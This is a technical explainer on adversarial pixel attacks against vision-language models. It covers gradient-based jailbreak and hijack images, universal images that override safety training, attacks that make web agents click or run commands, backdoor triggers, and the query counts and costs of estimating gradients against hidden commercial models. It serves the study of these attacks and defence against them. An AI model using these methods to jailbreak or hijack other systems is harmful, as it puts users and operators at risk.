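# Steering a vision-language model through its image input: why attacks on hidden models are hard to make effective

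## How a picture becomes text, and why small pixel changes can alter the answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, extract data from scanned forms and operate software from screenshots. A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Changing those numbers by amounts too small for a person to notice can change a VLM's answer, and an attacker who computes the changes carefully can sometimes choose the new answer. The difficulty depends mostly on whether the attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker who has them can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value, while one who can only send pictures and read replies has to work this out another way.

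### From pixels to words

The first step is usually resizing. Commercial services bill for images by size and document their rules. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude models on the standard resolution tier shrink a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1456×819 pixels, then pad it until both sides are multiples of 28. The model then divides the picture into small squares called patches and handles each one as a unit. Claude's patches measure 28×28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, so the shrunken screenshot takes 1,560 patches. Models from Claude 4.7 onward keep the screenshot at full size and use 2,691. OpenAI documents patches of 32×32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra and squares of 512×512 for older models such as GPT-4o. For Gemini 3 and 4, Google's *Media resolution* gives a default budget of about 1,120 tokens (units of model input) per image.

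The remaining steps are known for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some cut a large picture into tiles. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a design with up to 12 tiles of 384×384 pixels plus a thumbnail of the whole picture. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, works on a square of 896×896 pixels. Its vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns pixels into vectors, has about 417 million parameters. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the encoder divides the square into 4,096 patches of 14×14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The model then averages the vectors of neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 vectors.

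Language models represent every word or word fragment as a vector, called its embedding, and a connector converts the image vectors to the same length. In LLaVA, the early open VLM described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single matrix multiplication. The more recent Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of vectors into one. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also adds information from three intermediate depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. Some VLMs place special marker tokens around the image vectors to show which part of the input is a picture, but the language model processes the vectors with the same layers that it uses for words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the image vectors in the related Qwen2.5-VL as entering the context "like the embedding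 of any other token".

The language model then computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image vectors, the prompt and the text so far. The software samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

### Which steps a gradient can pass through

A gradient lists, for each input number, the rate at which some output changes as that number rises. Computers can calculate it efficiently, in one backward pass through the network, if every step is differentiable, meaning roughly that a tiny change in the input produces a proportionate tiny change in the output. Most of the pipeline is differentiable. Resizing takes weighted averages of pixels, cutting the image into patches only rearranges them, and the encoder, connector and language model consist of multiplications, additions and smooth or nearly smooth functions.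 In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built versions of several open VLMs that were differentiable from the pixels to the logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities.

Two steps between the pixels and the text are not continuous. Image files store whole numbers, so rounding removes very small differences, and sampling jumps from one token to another. Neither step protects the model much, because an attacker can calculate with fractional pixel values and round them afterwards, and can work with the token probabilities before sampling.

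Some VLMs also contain a discrete image tokenizer, which replaces each image vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The output stays the same until the vector moves closer to a different entry, then jumps, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested whether this protects against attacks. They avoided the zero gradient either by attacking the vectors just before the codebook or by calculating as though the codebook passed gradients through unchanged. In image classification with a tokenizer named UniTok, changing each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255 reduced average accuracy from 84.1% to zero.

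### Adversarial perturbations and the budget ε

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to alter a model's output. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most any pixel value may change. With ε = 16/255, every red, green and blue value may rise or fall by up to 16 levels, all at the same time. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, adopts 16/255 as common practice. Other papers instead limit the overall length of the change, which allows a few pixels to change a lot if the rest stay the same.

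Small pixel changes were known to fool image classifiers before VLMs existed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for slightly altered images that a network misclassifies. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two levels out of 255.

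Current VLMs are sensitive at a similar scale. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes attacks on Qwen3-VL that replace the apparent content of one picture with that of another at an ε of 4/255 or less. A judge model checks the answers to four questions about each altered picture, which is a stricter test than checking for one changed caption. *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports that pixel shifts of one level could switch certain unusually large internal activations on or off in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, another open model family. Activations are intermediate values, so switching them indicates that the network is sensitive but does not by itself give an attacker control over the answers.

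However, models differ in how easily an altered picture can steer them. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives an example in which an altered picture changes an answer from "a military tank" to "an ambulance". Such targeted changes generally succeed more often as the perturbation budget ε grows. The success rate exceeds 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets but stays around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. A low rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack suits it poorly.

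### Gradient descent on the pixels

Suppose that an attacker has the weights and wants the answer to be "an ambulance". The loss L measures how improbable the model finds that answer: it is the negative logarithm of the probability of those words, given the prompt and the picture. Ordinary training lowers a loss by adjusting the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move:

x_new = clip( x − α · sign(∇L(x)) )

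In this formula, x is the current picture and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, for each pixel value, and α is a small step size. Clipping moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the 0–255 range, to the nearest permitted value. Each repetition makes the chosen answer a little more probable. For an answer of several tokens, Carlini and colleagues scored each token as if the model had already written the ones before it, so one pass through the network gave the loss for the whole text.

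This works very well when the attacker has the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues made three open VLMs produce chosen toxic phrases in 100% of cases. They started from images of random noise and did not tightly limit the pixel changes, yet the changes were small. Two text-only attacks on Vicuna, the language model inside two of those VLMs, succeeded at most 8% of the time. Text is harder to search because tokens are discrete, whereas a pixel value can change gradually. The better text attack found a solution in only 11% of test cases where brute force had already shown that one existed, so the text attacks' failures did not prove that safe behaviour was robust.

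Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) obtained the same white-box result on a larger scale in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They sought jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. They attacked 30 open VLMs one at a time and succeeded against every one in fewer than 500 gradient steps. Safety training of the underlying language model did not noticeably slow the attacks.

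### Why the direction is worth so much

A simple linear model shows why small pixel changes can alter the answer. A colour picture of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. In this model, the score for an answer is a weighted sum of these values, and the weights all have the same size m, but some are positive and some negative. Changing one value by ε then shifts the score by εm, up if the change has the same sign as the weight and down if it has the opposite sign.

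An attacker who knows all the signs can make every change push the score in the intended direction, which shifts it by εmd. An attacker who picks the signs at random gets about half of them wrong, so the contributions mostly cancel. The typical remainder is εm√d, because the spread of a sum of d independent coin tosses grows with √d. At ε = 16/255 the shifts are as follows.

| Share of signs the attacker has right | Shift in the score |
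|---|---|
| All | 9,445m |
| 60% | 1,889m on average |
| 51% | 189m on average |
| Random guesses | about 24m, up or down |

The top figure exceeds the bottom one by a factor of √d ≈ 388. This ratio depends only on the number of values, not on m or ε, and would be about 1,552 at Gemma 3's input size. The middle rows matter for anyone without the weights, because guesses that are right only 51% of the time, over 150,528 values, still move the score almost eight times as far as random guesses typically do.

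Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which also introduced the one-step version of the sign formula. They tried the formula on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. A perturbation along the signs of the weights, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, raised the error rate to 99%.

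Experiments with random noise are consistent with this explanation. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise did little to protect networks against adversarial examples. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Similar networks misclassified 86 to 90% after training with random noise, compared with 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

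### Where the linear picture is only approximate

Deep networks are not weighted sums, and researchers dispute how far the linear account explains them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for it to apply, because designers choose near-linear components to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise by counting a network's linear pieces along straight lines from an image. The line in the adversarial direction crossed significantly more pieces than lines in random directions, which contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece.

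The gradient becomes a less reliable guide further from the current picture, so treating the network as flat weakens an attack. In the review by Wang and colleagues, a single step along the gradient's signs fooled ResNet-50, a standard classifier whose weights the attacker had, on 49.2% of images. Ten smaller steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, fooled it on 99.6% at the same ε.

Despite this objection, the factor √d still holds if the boundary between labels curves only slightly. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that, for linear classifiers, the gap between random and adversarial noise widens with dimension. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the result to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). They proved that, under the curvature condition, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest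 adversarial change to alter the label. Their estimates closely matched measurements on deep image classifiers. A network can have many small kinks and still satisfy the condition if they add up to little overall bending. For a VLM, the factor of 388 is best treated as a rough guide to scale.

Fawzi and colleagues also found that if an attacker can search only a random 1% of the dimensions, the best change there is only about ten times as long as the smallest one possible. So an attacker without the weights can gain a lot from an imperfect direction. One way to find such a direction is to estimate the gradient from the model's answers, though this takes additional queries.

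The other way is to use a surrogate, an open model on which an attacker prepares an image meant for a hidden one. The attacker hopes for transfer, which is when an image made on one model has its effect on another. Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer in their first experiments, but it was very uneven. Digits altered to fool one small network produced error rates between 2% and 87% on others, depending on the pair of networks.

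A surrogate need not be a complete VLM. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used only the image tokenizer to make a language model output a chosen caption. They altered a picture to match its tokens to those of a suitable target picture. Many VLMs start from public encoders, so these are a plausible starting point for an attacker. But developers often keep training the encoders, as the Qwen team did for Qwen3-VL, and the public copy then no longer matches the one in use.

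## What counts as control, and what counts as a hidden model

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* that their altered pictures steered GPT-5 in up to 97% of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues made jailbreak images that worked on every open VLM they attacked, but found that the same images had little or no effect on most other VLMs. These results are compatible because the first attack was meant to make GPT-5 describe the wrong picture, while the second was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Studies also differ in how much of the model the attacker can see and in what counts as success.

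### Four grades of control

An attacker can seek four levels of control over a VLM's output: making an answer wrong, making the model describe a different scene, changing its behaviour across many prompts, and dictating an exact sentence or tool call (a command the model issues to other software). The levels differ in how many outputs would satisfy the attacker, from almost any wrong answer at the first level to only one text for a dictated sentence.

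Security researchers call an attack untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular answer. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on VLMs, gives formulas in which an untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct answer and a targeted attack lowers the loss of the chosen one. An untargeted attack is usually enough to spoil an answer.

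Some people may want a spoiled answer to protect their privacy. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) describes photographs altered so that a VLM replies "Unknown" to intrusive questions, such as one about a skin condition, but still answers harmless questions correctly. An attacker may also want to waste a provider's money. *ChronoPatch* (2026) alters a small region of a picture so that the model keeps writing long after it would normally stop.

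Attacks that try to make a model describe a chosen scene often only spoil its answer. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined failed attempts by three earlier methods to do this to commercial models. Between 6% and 21% of the failures on GPT-4o, and between 45% and 76% on Gemini 2.0, produced vague answers with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". In these cases the pixel changes affected the answer but did not make the model describe the intended scene.

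To make a model describe a different scene, the attacker picks a target picture and alters another picture until the model describes the target instead. In one example from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, the original shows a waterbird, and the attacker wants the model to describe a rusty metal object lying partly under water. They also tried four phrasings of the request, and the success rate on each of three commercial models varied by at most three percentage points. All four phrasings asked for a description, though, so this test does not show how the same pictures would affect a model given a different task.

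To change a model's behaviour across prompts, an attacker needs an image that works with requests they did not prepare for. Such a universal image can serve as a jailbreak for any harmful request. Many different answers would satisfy the attacker, as long as each fits the request. The image therefore has to change how the model responds to the accompanying text, not just which object it sees.

Dictation is the most demanding grade because every token has to be right. Suppose an altered picture makes each token of a 20-token command 90% likely, given the tokens before it. If the software samples from these probabilities, the whole command appears only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. At 99% per token, it appears 82% of the time. Li and colleagues call it intractable to force a hidden model to output an exact text. When they attack commercial models, they aim for a false scene instead, choosing a picture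 that matches the text and trying to make the model describe that picture.

A false scene and a dictated action are harder to tell apart when the target is a software agent. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, attacked agents that look at a web page, choose an item on it and click. Their altered images made the agents choose the attacker's content and carry out the matching browser action in 91.9% of attempts on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier method. A page has a limited number of items to click, so making an agent choose the wrong one probably takes less control than dictating a sentence, though it can do as much harm.

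### What white-box attacks achieved in 2023

Three papers from 2023 demonstrated the higher grades of control on open models, using the weights. Carlini and colleagues achieved dictation, obtaining toxic phrases in 100% of cases. One of their four model variants had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training guided by people's ratings of answers. This training gave no visible protection. The average length of the pixel change was 2.71 for MiniGPT-4 with the training and 2.51 without it, a difference well within the spread of the measurements. The choice of model mattered more, since the attack needed a change of only 0.86 on LLaVA but 3.91 on LLaMA Adapter.

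Carlini and colleagues also found that dictating a short opening could change the rest of an answer. Once a model had begun with harmful text, it tended to produce more without further steering. One model normally refused to explain how to get away with murder, but it started giving steps when shown an altered image. The advice was poor, which the researchers attributed to the model's limited ability.

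Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, gave the clearest early example of a universal image. They adjusted an image to make a VLM more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences. The same image also made the model follow harmful instructions on subjects the sentences did not cover, including a request for help with a murder. In one version, they started from a photograph of a panda and changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255. Single images of this kind jailbroke MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA.

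Qi and colleagues' explanation draws on prompt tuning, which adapts a language model to a task by adjusting its input vectors while the weights stay fixed. An image supplies such vectors, and the researchers suggest that their image works like a set of examples of harmful writing, from which the model generalises.

Searching for text that would do the same job as the image took about 12 times as much computation. An image can vary in far more ways than text that takes up the same space in the model's input. A 224×224 colour image occupies 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input and can take about 10^362,507 forms, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10^128 combinations.

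*Image Hijacks* (2023) extended dictation to answers that contain the user's own words. Its "leak context" attack aimed to make the model repeat the user's text inside a template chosen by the attacker, which could pass private text to other software. The test templates consisted of random dictionary words, so the model was unlikely to produce them by chance. Across five starting photographs, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. During optimisation, some patches developed legible words from the intended output, such as "malware" and "download".

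An attacker who has the weights can therefore achieve even the most demanding grades of control. Whether an attacker without the weights can do the same depends on what else they can learn about the model.

### What an attacker can see of the model

Security papers usually sort access into white-box, grey-box and black-box. Dai and colleagues define white-box access as complete knowledge of the model and grey-box access as partial knowledge, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs. These labels are too coarse for VLMs because some outputs can reveal much more than others, so the table divides access into six levels.

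| Access | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | The whole model | Compute the gradient for any output |
| Shared public encoder | The part that turns pixels into vectors | Compute the gradient for the image vectors, but not for the answer |
| Scores for chosen outputs | The probability of any text the attacker names | Estimate a gradient from small changes in that probability |
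| Token probabilities | The likeliest tokens at each step of the model's own answer | Estimate a gradient if the wanted token is on the list |
| Text only | Finished answers | Compare answers to different pictures |
| No queries | Nothing from the target before the attack | Prepare pictures on surrogates |

An attacker loses the most information when access drops from scores for chosen outputs to text only. Suppose the answer an attacker wants has a probability of one in a million, and a pixel change raises this to 1.1 in a million. An attacker who can request the score sees the log-probability rise by 0.095 and knows that the change helped. With text only, the attacker would have to send the picture about a million times to see the wanted answer once. Token probabilities are also of little use here, because a list of the 20 most likely tokens will leave out such an improbable one.

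Commercial providers decide what their services return and can change this from one model to the next. Researchers who attack these services mostly assume the stricter levels of access. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy assume that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 return only text. The attacker in *ChronoPatch* sees only finished responses and uses their length as feedback.

Access to the target's answers does not always help much. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested two versions of an attack that first covers parts of a picture to find which regions most affect a model's answers, then computes the pixel changes on surrogates. One version used an open model to find these regions and never contacted the target. The other sent the target 121 queries per picture. With these queries, the success rate rose from 93% to 97% on GPT-5, from 81% to 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 64% to 70% on Claude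 Sonnet 4.6. With 100 pictures per model, these differences are within the margin of error. The result covers only one way of using queries, and an attacker might learn more from them in another way.

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) compares access levels more directly. "Hard-label" means the attacker sees only the final answer. White-box methods had the highest success rate, but the hard-label attack's rate was fairly close to those of the grey-box methods. The main target text was the single word "unknown", so the comparison gives little evidence about longer dictated answers.

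### Borderline cases

Some attacks described as black-box need more access than a typical user has. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) describes a method that computes no gradient but needs the model's probability of giving chosen harmful answers. The three open models tested in the paper can supply these probabilities. The method therefore belongs with attacks that need scores for chosen outputs, and its results do not carry over to a service that returns only text.

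A target can also share parts with the surrogates. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested the version of their attack that never contacts the target on five open VLMs. One of these, LLaVA-1.5, uses an encoder from CLIP, a widely used family of public image and text models, and the same encoder was among their surrogates. The attack succeeded on 81% of pictures against LLaVA-1.5, compared with 53% to 73% against the other four models. The shared encoder may not be the whole reason, since LLaVA-1.5 is also an old model. But the encoder gave the attacker exact gradients for this target's image vectors, so "shared public encoder" describes the access better than "no queries".

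The same could apply to a commercial model built on a public encoder, and the attacker might not know it. A high success rate on a closed model could therefore mean either that images transfer well between unrelated models or that the models were derived from the same earlier model.

Backdoors can look similar to adversarial images but need a different kind of access. An attacker plants a backdoor in the model itself, by contaminating its training data or changing its weights or architecture. The model then misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain trigger. Dai and colleagues describe the attacker's objective as a sum of two losses, one for the malicious answer when the trigger is present and one for the normal answer when it is absent. The second loss keeps the model useful, so its owner does not notice the change.

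A backdoored model has learned to respond to its trigger, so almost any mark can serve as one, such as a coloured square in one corner. An attacker who has not tampered with the model must find pixel changes that work on its existing weights. Success rates for backdoors therefore don't show how easily an outsider can control a hidden model.

### How researchers count successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that count as successes, but papers define success differently. For false scenes, a common rule comes from Li and colleagues. The target model describes both the altered picture and the target picture. Another model, the judge, then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success.

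This threshold is low. The judge is instructed to give scores of 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that are "related but not highly similar", and to ignore fine details. Li and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, the keyword matching rate (KMR). People label each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". A judge model then checks which keywords, or close synonyms, appear in the answer. The KMR is the share of attempts in which the answer contains at least a set fraction of the keywords (a quarter, half or all).

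The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. The target picture shows a dog catching a frisbee on a beach, and its keywords are "dog", "frisbee" and "beach". The attacker alters a photograph of an empty car park, and the model answers, "A dog stands beside a fence in a park." Under the judge's instructions, descriptions of the same subject with missing details score 0.5 to 0.7, and descriptions that share only a general theme score 0.3 to 0.5. A score of 0.5 would be reasonable, and the attempt would then count towards the ASR. The answer contains one of the three keywords, or 33%, so it passes the quarter threshold but fails the other two.

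The attack in this example had an effect, since the car park contained no dog. But an attacker who needed the model to report a frisbee or a beach would have failed.

Published results show the same gap. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests on GPT-5, the attack that counted as a success on 97% of pictures matched all three keywords on only 22%. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, where its M-Attack-V2 method had an attack success rate of 60% and matched all keywords in 20% of attempts.

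Raising the judge's threshold also lowers the attack success rate (ASR) considerably. The next table shows the ASR that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured at four thresholds for the version of their attack that queries the target.

| Similarity needed | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

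At a threshold of 0.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears somewhat more resistant than GPT-5. At 0.7, the attack succeeds about four times as often on GPT-5 as on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The threshold therefore affects comparisons between models as well as the overall success rate.

The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between attacks. Li and colleagues tested their method and an earlier one, AnyAttack, on 1,000 pictures. When the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.4, AnyAttack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 41.9% to 8.2%, so about four-fifths of its successes at 0.3 had scored below 0.4. The success rate of their own method fell from 86.8% to 61.4%. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack did slightly better than their method at 0.3 and slightly worse at 0.4.

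The rates at 0.4 and 0.5 were identical in that test, as were those at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge apparently used only a few round values. If many answers score exactly 0.3, the wording of the rule could matter a great deal. Li and colleagues require a score above 0.3, whereas Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accept 0.3 itself.

People mostly agree with the judge about which attempts succeeded. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy showed 300 answers to three annotators, who did not know the judge's verdicts. The annotators counted 77.7% as matching the intended scene and the judge counted 79.3%. They agreed with the judge on 93.7% of individual answers, which makes it unlikely that the high success rates are an artefact of the judge. However, the annotators, like the judge, were deciding whether an answer broadly matched the target, so their agreement does not mean that the answers contained the details an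 attacker might need.

The result of keyword matching depends on which words the labellers chose, and a common word can match by coincidence. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the older attack AttackVLM matched at least a quarter of the keywords in 13% to 17% of attempts on three commercial models, although its ASR was at most 3%. Some of those matches were probably accidental, so low figures at the quarter threshold are weak evidence of control.

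The two measures can also rank attacks differently. On GPT-5, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found an ASR of 97% for their own attack and 96% for the older one by Li and colleagues. But the older attack matched at least two of the three keywords on 63% of pictures, compared with 39% for the newer one, so it would have been the better choice for an attacker who cared about details.

Small samples and changing judges also make papers hard to compare. Many experiments use only 100 pairs of pictures, so a measured rate of 64% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 54% to 73%. Li and colleagues matched keywords with GPT-4o, while Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol for both measures. They note that both measures only approximate whether an answer carries the intended meaning, and that success rates may shift as providers update their models.

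### Measures for jailbreaks and dictated actions

Similarity to a target picture is irrelevant to a jailbreak, so researchers score jailbreaks in other ways. Schaeffer and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how harmful and how helpful each answer was, because a rude or incoherent answer would not help someone with a harmful goal. Some open VLMs scored about 15% on this scale without any attack, so a jailbreak score is informative only when compared with the score for an unaltered picture.

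A simple rule for checking dictated text can also mislead. Carlini and colleagues counted an answer as toxic if it contained the chosen word anywhere. In their text-only experiments, this included some answers in which the model swore at the user, then said it was joking and offered to help, though they found fewer than ten of these. Such answers are successes only if the attacker wanted the word itself rather than a hostile assistant.

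In an agent, the model's output is only one step toward an action. Han and colleagues point out that the surrounding software processes the page before the model sees it and interprets the answer afterwards, so success against the model does not establish control of the browser. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested altered image patches placed on web pages to make computer-using agents run a malicious command, and recorded 600 cases with five open-source or publicly available models. The success rates were 84.5% and 47.0% on two measures and 20.3% for the complete attack from image to action, so reporting only the highest figure would have overstated the practical danger about fourfold.

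### The argument that hidden models are hard to control

The case for thinking that hidden models are hard to control through pixels has five premises:

1. An attacker without the weights cannot compute the gradient that makes white-box attacks so effective.
2. Estimating the gradient from the model's answers takes a large number of queries.
3. Images prepared on surrogates carry over poorly to other models.
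4. Resizing, compression and deliberate defences weaken the pixel changes that do carry over.
5. Attackers have simpler routes, such as text-in-image attacks, which place readable words in the picture.

If all five hold, pixel attacks on hidden models should seldom work in practice, and few attackers should bother with them.

The first premise is true by definition when the whole model is secret, but a shared public encoder weakens it. The second and third must both be true, because an attacker needs only one working method, either estimating the gradient or using a surrogate. Simpler methods could explain why few people use pixel attacks, but they do not show that pixel attacks would fail.

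A premise may also hold for one grade of control and fail for another. For example, the premise that attacks transfer poorly fits the jailbreak results of Schaeffer and colleagues, but not the false scenes that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy induced in commercial models. The next sections test each premise, starting with the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient.

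## The cost of finding the right pixels by asking the model

An attacker without the model's weights cannot calculate a gradient directly but may be able to estimate one from the model's outputs. They change a picture slightly, send it to the model, record how the answer's score changes, and repeat this with other changes until they have enough measurements to estimate a useful direction. This is called a zeroth-order estimate because it uses only the function's values. Each measurement takes at least one query, which consists of a picture and prompt sent to the target model and the answer that comes back. The number of queries depends on how many pixel values the picture has, how accurate the direction must be, and what the model returns.

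### Measuring a gradient with pairs of queries

Suppose that the model returns a score f(x) for a picture x, such as the log-probability of the answer the attacker wants. The attacker draws a random direction u, a list with one random number for every pixel value. They then send two pictures, one shifted a small distance h along u and the other shifted the same distance the opposite way. The two-point estimate of the gradient is

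g = [f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)] u / 2h

The difference divided by 2h measures how steeply the score rises along u. Multiplying this slope by u gives a vector that points along u if the score rose and opposite to u if it fell. Chen, Wang and Wei (2024) used this formula in *Zer0-Jack* to jailbreak open VLMs.

A single estimate is poor, because a random direction has very little to do with the gradient. To see how much averaging helps, let the numbers in u be independent, with mean zero and variance one, and split each u into a part along the true gradient and a part at right angles to it. The parts along the gradient always add up, because g has the right sign every time. Their average over q directions is roughly the gradient's own length, |∇f|. The parts at right angles are random and mostly cancel. Each of the d − 1 perpendicular components keeps an error of about |∇f|/√q, which makes a total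 sideways error of about |∇f|√(d/q). The cosine of the angle between the averaged estimate and the true gradient is therefore

cos θ ≈ 1 / √(1 + d/q) = √(q / (q + d))

A cosine of 1 means the estimate points exactly the right way, and a cosine of 0 means it contains no information. For a 224×224-pixel colour picture, d is 150,528, and one pair of queries gives a cosine of about 0.0026.

An attacker might settle for a cosine of 0.1. In the linear model from the first section, where every pixel value matters equally, such an estimate gets the sign right for about 54% of the values. At ε = 16/255 it moves the score by about 756m, which is 8% of what the exact gradient would achieve but about 30 times as far as a random guess typically moves it.

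Setting √(q/(q + d)) equal to 0.1 gives q = d/99, or about 1,520 directions, which take 3,040 queries to measure. The gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to measure it again at every step. An attack of 100 steps takes 304,000 queries.

### What the queries would cost

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy put the price of a query at $0.00127 for GPT-5, $0.00171 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $0.00176 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the cost of 100 steps at a cosine of 0.1, using the lowest and highest of these prices.

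| Picture | Pixel values | Queries per step | Queries in total | Cost on GPT-5 | Cost on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 3,040 | 304,000 | $386 | $535 |
| 1024×1024 | 3,145,728 | 63,550 | about 6.4 million | $8,070 | $11,180 |

The cost in the second row is too low, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy worked with 224×224 pictures and larger pictures use more tokens. Even so, many organisations could afford either attack. Time is not a firm obstacle either. At one second per answer, 304,000 queries take three and a half days in sequence, but the 3,040 queries within each step are independent, so the attacker can send them all at once.

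The figure of 304,000 is not a strict minimum either. If the gradient hardly changed during the attack, the attacker could average all 152,000 directions and reach a cosine of about 0.71. An attacker can also take many inaccurate steps instead of a few accurate ones.

If money is not the main barrier, the obstacle must come from the calculation's other assumption, that the model returns an exact score for any answer the attacker names. A provider that returns only text does not reveal this score. It may also notice if one customer sends hundreds of thousands of nearly identical pictures.

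### What theory says about cleverer methods

Mathematicians have studied how many of these queries a better method could avoid. Their main theorems concern convex functions, which have a single valley. Nesterov and Spokoiny proved in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017) that methods using random directions need at most about d times as many steps as methods that use the true gradient, where d is the number of variables.

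Duchi, Jordan and colleagues studied noisy convex functions of d variables in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (2015). With two function evaluations per step, the error after a given number of steps is at most about √d times as large as with gradients. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so reaching the same error takes at most about d times as many steps. They also proved that no method using only function evaluations can do much better across all such functions.

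This result assumes that both evaluations in a pair contain the same random noise, so most of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Separately sampled answers from a VLM do not meet that condition. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht studied independent noise in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012). They proved that a gap between methods with and without gradients is unavoidable for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. They also found that noisy yes-or-no comparisons between two points allow the same rate of progress as noisy scores.

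A VLM's loss is not convex, so none of these theorems applies to it directly. The lower bounds also describe the hardest functions in a class, so an attacker could do better against a model whose answers depend mainly on a few pixel patterns, if they knew which patterns to try.

### Query attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first used these methods on image classifiers, which return a label and often a confidence score. ZOO, from 2017, estimated derivatives for individual pixel values, while NES estimated the gradient by averaging over random directions. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, which introduces the HardPatch attack, gives a figure of 500 to 2,000 queries for such methods. Square Attack tried random square-shaped changes and kept those that helped, without estimating a gradient. HopSkipJump needed only the label.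 It located the boundary between two labels, then sampled nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faced.

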